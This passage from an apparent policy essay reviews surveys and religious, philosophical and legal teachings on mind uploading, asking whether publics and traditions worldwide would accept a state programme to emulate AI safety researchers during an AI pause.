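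The paper also reports that people who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved less of uploading, whatever they believed about death. This effect was reportedly strongest among those uncertain about an afterlife, but the confidence intervals for the three belief groups overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

These participants were unusually secular. Of the 1,043 people first recruited, 34% called themselves atheists and 31% agnostics. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, show how much such a sample can mislead. In late 2024 they put the same questions about AI to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and to 1,099 from panels that match the census more closely. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific group was less religious and more liberal, and 64% had held a conversation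 with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group. In the Prolific group, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the more representative group.

Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI could not reliably explain the gap. Researchers therefore can't correct a Prolific sample just by giving more weight to its older or more conservative members. The links between traits and approval in the Helsinki studies may still hold more widely, but the average approval in those studies is a poor guide to any country's opinion.

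### Whether people would upload themselves

Angela Thornton of the University of Nottingham asked people more directly whether they would want to upload themselves. Her online survey from spring 2020, described in *Mind uploading* (Thornton, 2021), had 82 respondents, mainly in the United Kingdom. Just over a quarter said they would upload if their body were dying, and almost twice as many said they would not. Science fiction fans were more favourable to uploading, as in Finland.

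*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer study with 128 people from Prolific. They spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. One character lives in a luxurious virtual world, and the other wakes up in a robot's body under the sea. Afterwards, 38% of participants said they would upload if their body were dying.

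The paper concludes that favourability has increased significantly since 2020. But with samples this small, a gap of about 12 points could easily arise by chance. The second group had also just spent over an hour watching stories about uploading, and there was no control group that hadn't watched them. So it isn't clear that opinion changed.

Only 31% of participants had been very or extremely aware of uploading beforehand. The thought of no longer being strictly human troubled most of them, and few regarded an uploaded life as a direct continuation of the old one, yet most thought it would be worth living. Asked to choose between immortality and an extra term of life whose length they could set, 41% preferred the fixed term and over a third preferred immortality. A robot body and life as an avatar were both unpopular.

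Participants also ranked the three most appealing and the three most worrying features of uploading. A first choice counted for three points, a second for two and a third for one.

| Appealing feature | Points | Worrying feature | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| Greater happiness and well-being | 98 | Life losing its meaning | 71 |
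| No physical pain | 81 | Hacking and loss of privacy | 66 |
| Preserving brilliant minds | 59 | Being just a copy or clone | 66 |
| Possibly allowing humanity to survive | 48 | Someone else owning one's mind | 64 |

Two of these reasons, preserving brilliant minds and helping humanity survive, come closest to the case for emulating AI safety researchers. Together they earned 107 points, far fewer than staying with loved ones did, even though one of the stories was about saving the last remnants of humanity as brain scans. People who like the idea of uploading seem to like it mainly for themselves and their families, and a programme to emulate a dozen scientists would not offer them that.

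Most of the main worries are about what other people might do to an upload, and good laws and security could address some of them. People would probably worry more if a state owned the computer and had urgent work for the upload to do.

### Uploading and AI restrictions in the same survey

The most relevant American data come from the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, began in 2021. The first wave asked how much moral concern people felt for various kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* reports an average score of 3.33 for exact digital copies of human brains, compared with 2.46 for characters in video games. About 59% of respondents wanted welfare standards for sentient AI, but only 37% wanted to give it legal rights. Many people would apparently want a digital person treated kindly, but would not give that person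 a right to refuse work.

People can care about digital copies that already exist without approving of making them. In a supplement to the survey, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 American adults about uploading itself and about slowing and banning AI. They ran it between May and July 2023 and matched the sample to the census for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The percentages below are from Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*.

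| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72% support |
| Global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71% support |
| Regulation that slows AI development | 71% support |
| Global ban on sentience in robots and AI | 70% support |
| Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% support |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% support |
| Uploading human minds to computers | 59% oppose |

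The 59% is the best available estimate of how many people in any country oppose uploading. It looks less favourable than the Helsinki results, and the secular Prolific sample explains only part of the difference. If 70% of that sample had believed in an afterlife and the rest had been evenly divided between uncertainty and disbelief, its average approval would have fallen from about 4.2 to about 4.1, still slightly above neutral. The difference in questions probably matters more. In the Helsinki story one man risks his own life and succeeds, and a reader can think he had every right to do so while disliking uploading in general.

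The American figures are approximate too. When the Sentience Institute asked people whether they supported regulation that slows AI, 71% said yes, but when it asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. The two figures add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some people agree with whatever statement they see. The figure for opposition to uploading could be several points too high or too low for the same reason.

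A moratorium with emulation as its purpose would appeal most to people who support both a pause and uploading. If 59% of those with an opinion opposed uploading, at most 41% of the sample can have supported both. The true share could be as low as 10%, or lower if many people had no opinion on uploading. The same people answered the questions on uploading and on AI, and the data are public, so a researcher could count the people who support both.

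Some evidence suggests the overlap is towards the lower end. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw greater risk in AI were more supportive of banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Many of them might see uploaded minds as similar. Science fiction fans felt more positive about AI and trusted it more. If they also like uploading, as they do in Finland, its strongest supporters may often be people who see little need for a pause.

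*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey to study who supports AI regulation. Support for both slowing AI and banning it was higher among people who saw more risk in AI and among people who trusted the government, and lower among people who trusted AI companies. Trust in government might make a state emulation programme easier to accept, but fear of advanced technology probably would not.

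### Countries with no data

| Study | Respondents | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|
| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 | 268 | United States |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 | 684 | Finland |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2021, and the 2023 paper | 1,007 | Not reported, all native English speakers |
| Thornton, 2020 survey | 82 | Mainly the United Kingdom |
| Thornton and colleagues, 2024 | 128 | Not reported |
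| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | 1,099 | United States |

None of these studies has a sample from China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia or any Gulf state. The only sample from the European Union is Finnish, so there is no data from France, Germany or the Netherlands, whose consent matters because ASML is based there. The British evidence comes from 82 people, some of whom may have lived elsewhere.

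Researchers in Asia or Russia may have published surveys in their own languages that Western authors have overlooked. Western authors have also overlooked each other's work. Thornton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only two published studies dealt with mind uploading, both from the Helsinki group, although the 2023 paper had already appeared.

A survey about digital immortality could only partly substitute for one about mind uploading. Companies in China and elsewhere already sell chatbots that imitate dead relatives, and a customer may want to hear his mother's voice again without believing that the chatbot is his mother. Approval of such a product would be weak evidence of how people view mind uploading.

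### Ranking countries by belief in an afterlife

With so little data, it is tempting to predict national attitudes from religion. If believers in an afterlife approve less of uploading, countries with more believers should approve less. The 2023 paper's figures turn this idea into a formula:

average approval = 3.91*b* + 4.21*u* + 4.58*n*

Here *b* is the share of a country's people who believe in an afterlife, *u* the share who are uncertain and *n* the share who think there is none. Pew Research Center's 2023–24 study of American religion found that about 70% of adults believed in heaven, hell or both. With *b* at 0.7, the formula gives the United States an average between 4.00 and 4.11, depending on how the remaining 0.3 is split between *u* and *n*.

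China would rank near the top. Pew has reported that only about one in ten Chinese adults identify with a religion, and if just as few believed in an afterlife, China's average would be between 4.18 and 4.51. Japan and the more secular countries of Europe would probably come next, followed by the United States. India would be lower, and the Gulf states, where belief is probably close to universal, would be at the bottom with about 3.9. Russia is hard to place because many Russians call themselves Orthodox without being devout. Pew's 2024 survey of religious beliefs in 36 countries asked about life after death but did not include China, Russia or any Gulf state, so the top and bottom of this ranking are guesses.

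Even if the formula were valid, it would predict little disagreement between countries. The average would be 3.91 in a country where everyone believed and 4.58 in one where nobody did, both close to neutral on a seven-point scale. A government would be unlikely to refuse a treaty over such a small difference.

The formula may not be valid, because using it to rank countries commits the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants themselves were less literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had settled in states where other people were well educated.

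Something similar could happen with uploading. The 2023 study compares believers and non-believers who are similar in many other ways, since all are native English speakers who take paid online surveys. It therefore can't measure what makes some countries more welcoming to new technology than others. The share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products is about 40 percentage points higher in China than in the US. If even a little of that enthusiasm extended to uploading, it could outweigh the 0.67-point difference between complete belief and complete disbelief. A religious country could then approve of uploading more than a secular one if it were more enthusiastic about technology.

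The effect of belief may also vary by country. The American and Finnish samples of 2018 differed in how religion was related to disapproval, even though both countries have a Christian history. There is no good reason to assume that the effect found among English speakers on Prolific would have the same size, or even the same direction, in Riyadh or Mumbai.

Familiarity with science fiction could also change the order. In the Finnish samples, people who scored two points higher on the science fiction scale rated uploading about 0.4 to 0.6 points more favorably, a gap almost as large as that between non-believers and believers. Chinese audiences know the subject well. In *The Wandering Earth II*, one of the most successful Chinese films of 2023, a computer scientist tries to give his dead daughter a digital life. However, applying the Finnish figure to whole countries would repeat the same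 fallacy. Nobody knows, either, whether science fiction makes people approve of uploading or whether people who already like such ideas read more of it.

### What people elsewhere believe about minds and bodies

"Belief in an afterlife" covers very different expectations. The 2023 paper's group of 340 believers combined people who expected to live for ever in one place, people who expected to be reborn and people who had no idea what would come next. Most English-speaking believers probably have a Christian picture in mind, so the group's average may not reflect the views of Hindus or Buddhists. A country's main religion is also an unreliable guide to what its people expect after death. In Pew's large survey of India, published in 2021, only about 40% of Hindus said they believed in reincarnation. In China, many people who claim no religion still make offerings to their ancestors and tend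 their graves.

Uploading would also make little sense to people who could not imagine a mind apart from its body, but this seems to be a minor problem. The psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues (2021) asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu about the abilities of people, animals and other things, such as whether beetles can get hungry or remember. In all five countries, people grouped thinking and remembering separately from hunger and other bodily sensations. Chinese and Ghanaian readers could therefore probably follow the story of the scientist about as well as Finnish readers do.

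People in the five places disagreed about whether to group social emotions, such as love or pride, with the mind, the body or neither. People who connect love with the body may feel that an upload that remembers everything still lacks what made the person worth saving. This matters because Thornton's participants valued staying with loved ones above everything else.

A study of Tibetan monks is a stronger reason to distrust predictions based on people's beliefs. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2018) compared attitudes to death among Hindus, Westerners and several groups of Buddhists. The Tibetan monks denied more firmly than any other group that a person has a self that continues through time. The researchers expected this to make them less afraid of death, but the monks feared it more than any other group. They were also the least willing to shorten their own lives so that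 another person could live longer. Predicting the monks' attitude to uploading from their doctrine might be the same mistake.

Laakasuo and colleagues argue that rules about how souls may move are close to universal. They cite ancient Egypt, Greek myths about Hades, and shamans in Siberia and Latin America whose spirits leave their bodies. If they are right, people almost everywhere would have moral feelings about uploading, though not necessarily the same ones. Some of the societies they describe welcome spirit travel, while others fear it or allow it only to experts. Societies that allow it only to experts might accept uploading for a few specialists more easily than uploading for everyone.

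These studies suggest that the ranking's failure is serious. Enough people seem to understand the idea of a mind apart from its body for a survey in many countries to work, but stated beliefs about the soul or the self are a poor basis for predicting the results. China's secular population is one reason to think it might approve of uploading more than the United States does, but the evidence is too weak for a government to rely on in negotiations.

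### From a story to a state programme

Even good data on whether people approve of the scientist in the story would not show whether they would support a government emulation programme, because the story leaves out most of the difficulties such a programme would face.

In the story, the scientist experiments only on himself and the upload works, but a state would spend public money for decades, and its early attempts might produce damaged minds that suffer. The tiny machines in the story also replace his neurons one at a time while he is alive, whereas existing scanning methods start with a dead brain. Readers might be less forgiving of a story that began with a government laboratory slicing up a volunteer's brain.

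The two later Helsinki papers used a story in which the body dies so that readers would not have to think about two copies of one mind. But much of the appeal of emulation for AI safety is that one trusted researcher could be copied a thousand times. Only 28% of participants in Thornton and colleagues' study would accept surviving as a copy. That question was about their own survival, so they might feel differently about copies of a stranger, but nobody seems to have asked them.

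Approval of the scientist can also mean only tolerance. A libertarian may think that adults should be free to upload themselves and still object to paying taxes for it. One statement in the 2018 American study was that a scientist who makes progress with such technology should be rewarded, which is closer to public support. But the team averaged the answers to it with those to nine other statements, so the published score doesn't separate people who would fund the research from people who would only tolerate it.

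Surveys could also overstate opposition to uploading. Some of the Americans who oppose it may have imagined billionaires living for ever or a world without bodies. They might accept the uploading of ten volunteers in a guarded laboratory if they believed the alternative was an uncontrollable superintelligence. Thornton's participants worried about unequal access, an objection that would be weaker if nobody could buy a place.

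A survey experiment could test these possibilities fairly cheaply. Researchers would describe an emulation programme to several thousand people in each country and vary the details at random. The programme's stated purpose might be to cure disease, to extend life or to make advanced AI safe. It might belong to the respondent's own government, a foreign one or an international body, and it might or might not require AI companies to stop developing stronger systems in the meantime. Random assignment would let the researchers measure how much each detail changed support. In China they could add a list experiment to limit preference falsification.

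## Religious and political teachings on uploading

Pollsters have asked almost nobody outside the United States, Britain and Finland about mind uploading. Religious and political traditions are another source of evidence, because their teachers have argued for centuries about what a person is and what survives death. Few of these teachers have ruled on uploading itself, so many of the conclusions below are inferences from older teachings.

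A tradition may teach that the copy would not be the person whose brain was scanned, or that nobody should make a copy at all. The first objection would matter most to people who hope to live forever. It matters less for an AI pause, because an emulated scientist could work on alignment without being the person who was scanned. A teaching that the copy is not a person at all might even make the plan easier to accept, because making the copy work would then not be slavery.

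### Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has one of the most detailed positions. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, describes each human being as a single nature, both material and spiritual. In Catholic teaching the soul survives death, but the note quotes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that separation from the body goes against the soul's nature. On this view, the mind normally needs the body to know anything in this life.

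The note also criticises functionalism, the theory that a mind consists of its functions, so that a machine with the same functions would also have a mind. Advocates of emulation need some version of this theory. The Vatican says that even a general AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". An emulation would have a better claim to a mind than a chatbot, but it would still have no living human body, so the argument seems to apply to it too.

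The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) comes closer to describing uploading. It observes that people can come to think of self-awareness as information to be moved to digital media more durable than flesh. It finds many features of what Francis called "neo-Gnosticism" in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. The ancient Gnostics hoped to free the spirit from the material world. The Commission holds that the immortal soul organises matter into a living body, and that the body is essential to who someone is. On this account, a brain scan would record how the matter is arranged but not the soul that arranges it.

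Some of the International Theological Commission's objections do not depend on the soul. It fears that technology will divide humanity into an enhanced, perhaps immortal class and a primitive one, and asks who would have the power to assign people to each. It worries that transhumanist dreams divert money and energy from people who are suffering now. It also repeats the Church's teaching that nobody may treat a human being as a mere instrument of the species or of society. A programme that copied scientists to save humanity would come close to doing that if the copies were human beings.

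The Commission is more sympathetic to an AI pause than to uploading. It warns that the effects of artificial general intelligence could escape human control, and that developers are racing towards it, sometimes without the caution that comes from recognising limits. A Catholic politician who followed this text could support a pause but oppose mind uploading as its purpose.

These texts differ in authority. The Commission advises the Church's doctrinal office, according to the news site Zeale, and Pope Leo XIV approved the publication of its text but did not write it. An encyclical carries more weight, and Leo devoted his first, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), published by the American bishops' conference, reports one speaker's view that Christianity's most original contribution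 to the debate is the conviction that human beings always transcend "their data profiles and any possible technical simulation".

Catholic teaching still leaves some room for brain emulation as research. The Church forbids killing a patient to obtain a scan, but its Catechism permits organ donation after death and autopsies for scientific research, so a Catholic could perhaps in good conscience donate their brain for scanning after a natural death. It would be harder for the Church to decide how to treat an emulation that seemed conscious. It condemns in vitro fertilisation yet regards the children born from it as full persons, so it could condemn making emulations and still demand protection for existing ones. That reasoning might not extend to emulations, however, because the children are human organisms and an emulation would not be.

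The best-known Catholic dissenter is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who died in 1955. He believed that evolution was drawing human minds together into a single layer of thought around the earth and finally into union with Christ. In 1962 the Vatican warned readers about errors in his books. The Franciscan sister Ilia Delio develops his ideas in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020), where she treats AI as part of this evolution. But she hopes for technology that connects people, and is wary of the transhumanist wish to perfect individuals. Neither writer's work would help much in winning the Church's approval for uploading.

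### Evangelical Protestants in the United States

American evangelicals put less weight on Aquinas and more on the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own image. The Southern Baptists, the country's largest Protestant denomination, have worked on AI for longer than most churches. In 2019 their ethics commission, the ERLC, released a statement of principles with more than 70 signatories that rejects using AI in medicine to improve, change or complete human beings. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which describes humans as the only creatures that bear moral responsibility for technology. The resolution also says that "God alone has the power to create life", as quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*.

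The resolution calls on government and industry to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment", as quoted in The Christian Post, and does not oppose new technology in general. On this basis, Southern Baptists could support AI safety rules and possibly a pause. But in their view, an emulated scientist would lack the God-given standing that makes someone responsible for anything.

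Article XV of *Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement on AI, denies that "the uploading of minds" can secure immortality or perfection, and compares such hopes to the Tower of Babel. Read literally, this objection would not apply to a government laboratory that used uploading for alignment research rather than to offer eternal life. Other articles would be more of an obstacle, because they deny that a person is reducible to information, that any law can turn a machine into a person, and that a machine can be wise, on the grounds that wisdom begins with the fear of God.

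On this view, an emulated researcher would be an ingenious tool, and its owners would answer to God for whatever it did. Someone who accepted the articles might let doctors test drugs on such a tool but still refuse to trust it with the future of humanity. The preface to *Image and Artifact* presents the statement as a contribution to the church's reflection, not a final word, so it has less standing than a resolution a denomination has voted on.

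The body also matters to how evangelicals worship. Baptist Press reports a Southern Baptist resolution on the importance of the physically gathered church in a digital age. If watching a service by video is a poor substitute for attending in person, taking part as an upload with no body is presumably worse.

Some Protestant philosophers doubt that people have a soul separate from the body. Nancey Murphy, who taught at Fuller Theological Seminary, argues that a human being is a wholly physical creature whom God will raise from the dead. Lynne Rudder Baker went further, holding that a person is a being with a first-person perspective and that the same person could in principle come to have an artificial body. Her view removes the objection that a person cannot exist in silicon, but it does not settle which upload, if either, would be the original person if technicians made two, since two separate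 people cannot both be the same person.

Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, are more enthusiastic. Latter-day Saint scripture describes spirit as a very fine kind of matter, and the church teaches that people can become like God. The association's members see technology as one way to do so. They are few and independent of the church, but they show that a religion with firm beliefs about the soul can also give people reasons to favour transhumanism.

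### Russian Orthodoxy and cosmism

Orthodox Christians regard becoming like God, or *theosis*, as the purpose of human life. They believe people reach it by God's grace, through prayer and self-denial, so they would regard a machine version of it as a counterfeit. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, has condemned transhumanism in several speeches.

The Church's official teaching on cloning is the closest it has to one on uploading. In 2000 its bishops adopted a social doctrine that calls human cloning a challenge to the image of God in people, because freedom and uniqueness belong to that image. A clone shares only its donor's genes and develops its own mind. An emulation would begin with the donor's memories and character too, so the objection about uniqueness should apply more strongly to it, especially if a laboratory ran a thousand copies.

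Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to bring back to life every person who had ever died. He reasoned that children owe their lives to their parents, and that a generation that enjoys progress while its ancestors remain dead is living at their expense. He wanted armies to give up war and work on controlling nature instead. Later writers grouped him with the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and others as the "Russian cosmists".

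Cosmism gives uploading only partial support. Fedorov wanted to reassemble bodies from their scattered particles, and he would probably have thought a digital copy fell short of what the living owe the dead. But he also made victory over death a public duty, and an advocate of a state emulation programme could borrow that idea more easily than anything in American transhumanism.

The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011, adopted uploading as a goal. Its plan had four stages: people would control a robot body with their thoughts by about 2020, surgeons would move a dying patient's living brain into such a body by 2025, an artificial brain would receive the patient's personality by 2035, and a hologram-like body would follow by 2045. Nobody has transplanted a human brain into a robot, and the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and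 colleagues gave a median date for human emulation 90 years later than Itskov's date for the artificial brain.

Itskov looked for support from religious leaders. An Orthodox archbishop, a Tibetan lama and a Hindu teacher spoke at his 2013 congress in New York. He also wrote to the UN secretary-general. His initiative seems never to have become a Russian state programme.

### Islamic law and theology

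The Quran says that the spirit belongs to God's command and that people have little knowledge of it. Muslim theologians have nevertheless written a great deal about how the soul and body are related. The argument most relevant to uploading comes from al-Ghazali, who died in 1111. He was defending the resurrection of the body against philosophers who asked how God could rebuild one that had rotted. He answered that God could return the soul to a body made of new matter, since the soul, not the body, makes a person who he is.

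Taken on its own, that argument rests on the claim that only God can send a soul anywhere, and it contains no objection to silicon. On this view, engineers who emulated a dead man's brain would have copied an instrument that his soul once used. The copy could be useful, but it would not be the man, whose soul would be awaiting judgment.

Islamic jurists usually judge a new technology by comparing it with one they have already ruled on. In 1997 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which serves the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, prohibited human cloning. Jurists have also restricted cosmetic surgery, except when it is medically necessary, because it alters God's creation. Both rulings would make a cautious jurist suspicious of uploading.

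They also disagree about when a person is dead, which would matter because a scan destroys the brain. In 1986 the Academy accepted the irreversible end of all brain function as death, even if machines keep the heart beating. A year later a council of the Muslim World League in Mecca allowed doctors to switch off such machines but did not recognise death until the heart and breathing had stopped. Technicians would want fresh tissue, but if they began to preserve the brain while the heart was still beating, the council would regard this as killing the patient, while the Academy might not.

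Jurists have accepted autopsies and organ transplants partly on the principle that necessity can permit what is otherwise forbidden. An advocate of emulation might apply the same principle by arguing that humanity could not survive advanced AI without emulated scientists. A jurist would want proof that no lawful alternative existed, which would be hard to supply because living researchers might be able to solve alignment.

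Roy Jackson, a philosopher of religion, argues in *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020) that Islamic thought contains its own ideas that can support transhumanism. He draws on writers such as Muhammad Iqbal, a poet and philosopher from British India, who held that the self must earn immortality through effort. Jackson's readers are mainly academics. No major council of Islamic jurists seems to have ruled on mind uploading.

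### Hindu and Buddhist arguments about consciousness

Christians and Muslims usually attribute thought and memory to the soul, but two influential Hindu schools, Samkhya and Advaita Vedanta, attribute them to matter. They teach that the mind is subtle matter and that the true self is pure awareness, which witnesses what the mind does. A perfect emulation might therefore have all the donor's memories and opinions without being aware of anything. Swami Sarvapriyananda, who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, similarly distinguishes intelligence from consciousness when discussing AI.

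Advaita Vedanta teaches that there is ultimately only one self, present in everyone, so uploading could not move a person's self into a computer. A subtle body carries the effects of past actions from one life to the next, but an electron microscope would not record it. Someone who seeks release from the cycle of rebirth would also have little reason to want a thousand extra years in a computer.

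The Charvakas were Indian materialists whose ideas survive mainly in their opponents' books. They taught that consciousness arises when the physical elements combine, as the power to intoxicate arises when ingredients ferment. A Charvaka could therefore accept that the right arrangement of matter might think. But the school also identified the self with the living body, so an upload would be a different person from the original.

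Buddhists deny that a fixed self exists. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, a classic Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena compares a life to a lamp that burns all night. The flame at dawn is neither the same flame as at dusk nor a different one, and he says the same of a person who dies and the person reborn. On this view, there is no deep fact about whether an upload "is" the donor. Two copies are not a paradox either, because no single self has to be in two places. James Hughes, an American sociologist and former Buddhist monk, uses such arguments to support transhumanism.

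Other Buddhist thinkers would object that a computer cannot produce consciousness by itself. The Indian philosopher Dharmakirti argued in the seventh century that each moment of awareness must be caused by an earlier one, which matter alone cannot supply. On this view, a computer would be conscious only if an existing stream of consciousness came to depend on it. In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the present Dalai Lama said that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the computer could serve as a basis for consciousness. He joked that a scientist who had spent his life on computers might be reborn in one. In 2012 Itskov's initiative announced that it had the Dalai Lama's support, but it had an obvious interest in saying so.

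A Buddhist may care more about the purpose of uploading than about its metaphysics. Buddhists regard craving continued existence as a cause of suffering, which counts against uploading to escape death. Emulating a few volunteers to protect everyone else is closer to the ideal of the bodhisattva, who postpones final release to help all living beings. A Buddhist would also ask whether the emulations suffered, and early ones might. But doctrine is a weak guide to feelings, as the Tibetan monks' fear of death showed.

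### Confucian and Marxist arguments in China

Confucius declined to speculate about death, saying that his student did not yet understand life. Confucian objections to uploading are therefore more likely to concern the family than the soul. The *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that we receive our bodies, down to the hair and skin, from our parents, and that filial piety begins with not damaging them. Uploading someone by slicing up their brain would be an extreme case of such damage. Zhu Xi, the leading Confucian of the twelfth century, thought the dead could respond to offerings because their descendants share the same *qi*, or vital matter. By this account, an upload would share no *qi* with its grandchildren.

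Other Confucian arguments are less hostile. The philosopher Xunzi wrote in the third century BC that funeral rites express the feelings of the living, and that only the common people think they concern ghosts. His followers could talk to a digital grandfather on the family altar without believing he was there. The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read Confucius as teaching that a person is the sum of his or her roles, such as daughter, teacher or friend. An upload that kept advising its children might keep some of those roles. A hundred copies of one father would be much harder to fit into a family, as would a patriarch who never died or made way for his son.

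Ruiping Fan, a bioethicist in Hong Kong, argues that in Confucian medicine the family, not the patient alone, makes the important decisions. By that standard, a Chinese scientist who volunteered for emulation would need the agreement of her parents, husband and children. Western proposals tend to assume that the volunteer's own consent is enough.

China also has a long tradition of seeking to escape death. Daoist adepts tried diet, breathing exercises and elixirs. Some of the elixirs contained mercury and are said to have poisoned several emperors. Most adepts hoped to refine the body rather than leave it behind, so their goal was closer to that of today's longevity clinics than to uploading.

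The Communist Party's official philosophy is materialism, so its members must be atheists. Marxists hold that matter came before mind and that consciousness is a function of the brain. That seems to remove the main religious obstacle to uploading, but Marxist writings suggest other objections. Friedrich Engels expected scientists one day to trace thought to molecular and chemical motions in the brain, but he asked whether that would exhaust the essence of thought. Karl Marx wrote that the human essence is the "ensemble of the social relations" and does not reside in the single individual, so a Marxist could object that a connectome, which maps only one individual, would not capture it.

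Chinese university students are taught a version of this argument in their compulsory course on Marxism. Recent editions of the textbook describe AI as an imitation of human reasoning that lacks emotion, will and a social nature. An emulation would be harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it would copy the processes behind a donor's emotions and will. Marxists might still argue that consciousness comes from labour and life in society, and that a mind that a laboratory can switch off and duplicate does not really take part in either.

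Marxists would also ask who owns the computer an upload runs on. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the American economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people do nearly all the work, for wages close to the cost of running them. Hanson is not very troubled by this prospect. A Marxist would see it as the final victory of capital, with workers who are themselves part of the machinery. The Party might object less to emulations owned by the Chinese state.

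### Transhumanism and European human dignity

Transhumanists make the most direct argument for uploading. They believe that a mind is a pattern that could exist in different materials, and that adults should be free to change or preserve their own minds. Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Its declaration supports personal choice over life extension and concern for all sentient beings, including any future artificial minds. It also calls for careful work on the risks of new technologies, and nothing in it rules out an AI pause.

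Many transhumanists would oppose an AI pause. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil wants uploading and expects advanced AI to make it possible, so a pause would delay it. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calls it a form of murder to block AI that could have prevented deaths. The strongest supporters of uploading therefore often oppose a pause, and the leaders of MIRI are unusual in wanting both. Not all transhumanists believe in uploading. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher who defends genetic enhancement, thinks it is implausible.

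The main European counterargument is secular and has the force of law. The first articles of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's constitution both declare human dignity inviolable. German judges often interpret dignity with a formula from the lawyer Günter Dürig, which says that a state violates a person's dignity by degrading them to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this reasoning to strike down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state could not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, even if the passengers were likely to die anyway.

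Emulated scientists in a safety programme would resemble those passengers in that their makers would use them to save everyone else. A mind with a thousand copies would also be highly replaceable. If a court decided that emulations were human beings, the programme could hardly copy, pause or delete them at will. If it decided they were not, the formula would protect only the donor.

A European judge might not accept a volunteer's consent as enough to permit scanning. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing in a nightclub on grounds of human dignity, even though the man being thrown wanted to keep his job. But in 2020 the German court derived from dignity a right to choose one's own death and to seek help in doing so. A terminally ill volunteer could cite that judgment, and opponents could cite the court's judgment about the airliner.

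In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas added an argument from equality against parents designing their children's genes. He argued that a designed person could not see herself as the sole author of her life or as the equal of those who designed her. Programmers who could edit an emulation's motives would have far more power over it than any parent has over a child. Bostrom has replied to critics of this kind that posthuman beings could have dignity too, and that respect for them need not reduce respect for ordinary people. His reply shows how we ought to treat emulations that exist, but not that a government should make them.

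### Whether secular people would accept uploading

Uploading could face resistance even in secular or technophile countries. When the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed members of their profession in 2020, about two-thirds leaned towards atheism and a little over half towards a physicalist view of the mind. Yet 54% thought a person would die if their brain were replaced with a digital emulation, and only 27% thought the person would survive. The Helsinki surveys do suggest that secular countries would resist uploading less, since people who believed in an afterlife approved of it less.

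Most of these philosophers work in English, and they are hardly typical of their countries. But they show that people who don't believe in a soul can still object to uploading. A materialist may believe that she is a particular living animal, so destroying the animal kills her, however good the copy is. She may also note that if the scan had left her unharmed, nobody would say she had moved into the computer. The English philosopher Derek Parfit, who saw his own view as close to the Buddha's, thought that survival in the ordinary sense matters less than we suppose, and that a copy with our memories and character would be about as good. His argument is famous partly because many readers find it hard to live by.

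Doubts about identity would not stop a government that needed only the scientists' skills. Two other secular objections, about equality and control, would be more serious. Officials would choose a few donors whose copies might become the most powerful people in the world. Whoever runs the computer can also pause an upload, alter it, question it without its knowledge or copy it against its will, which is more power than any prison gives a state over anyone. A Chinese atheist who worries about surveillance might find this control more frightening than a devout Indian villager would.

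So materialism removes one reason to reject uploading but does little to answer the others. It may even add one, because a person who thinks emulations are conscious has to care what happens to them, unlike a believer who thinks they are soulless.

### Which teachings reach governments

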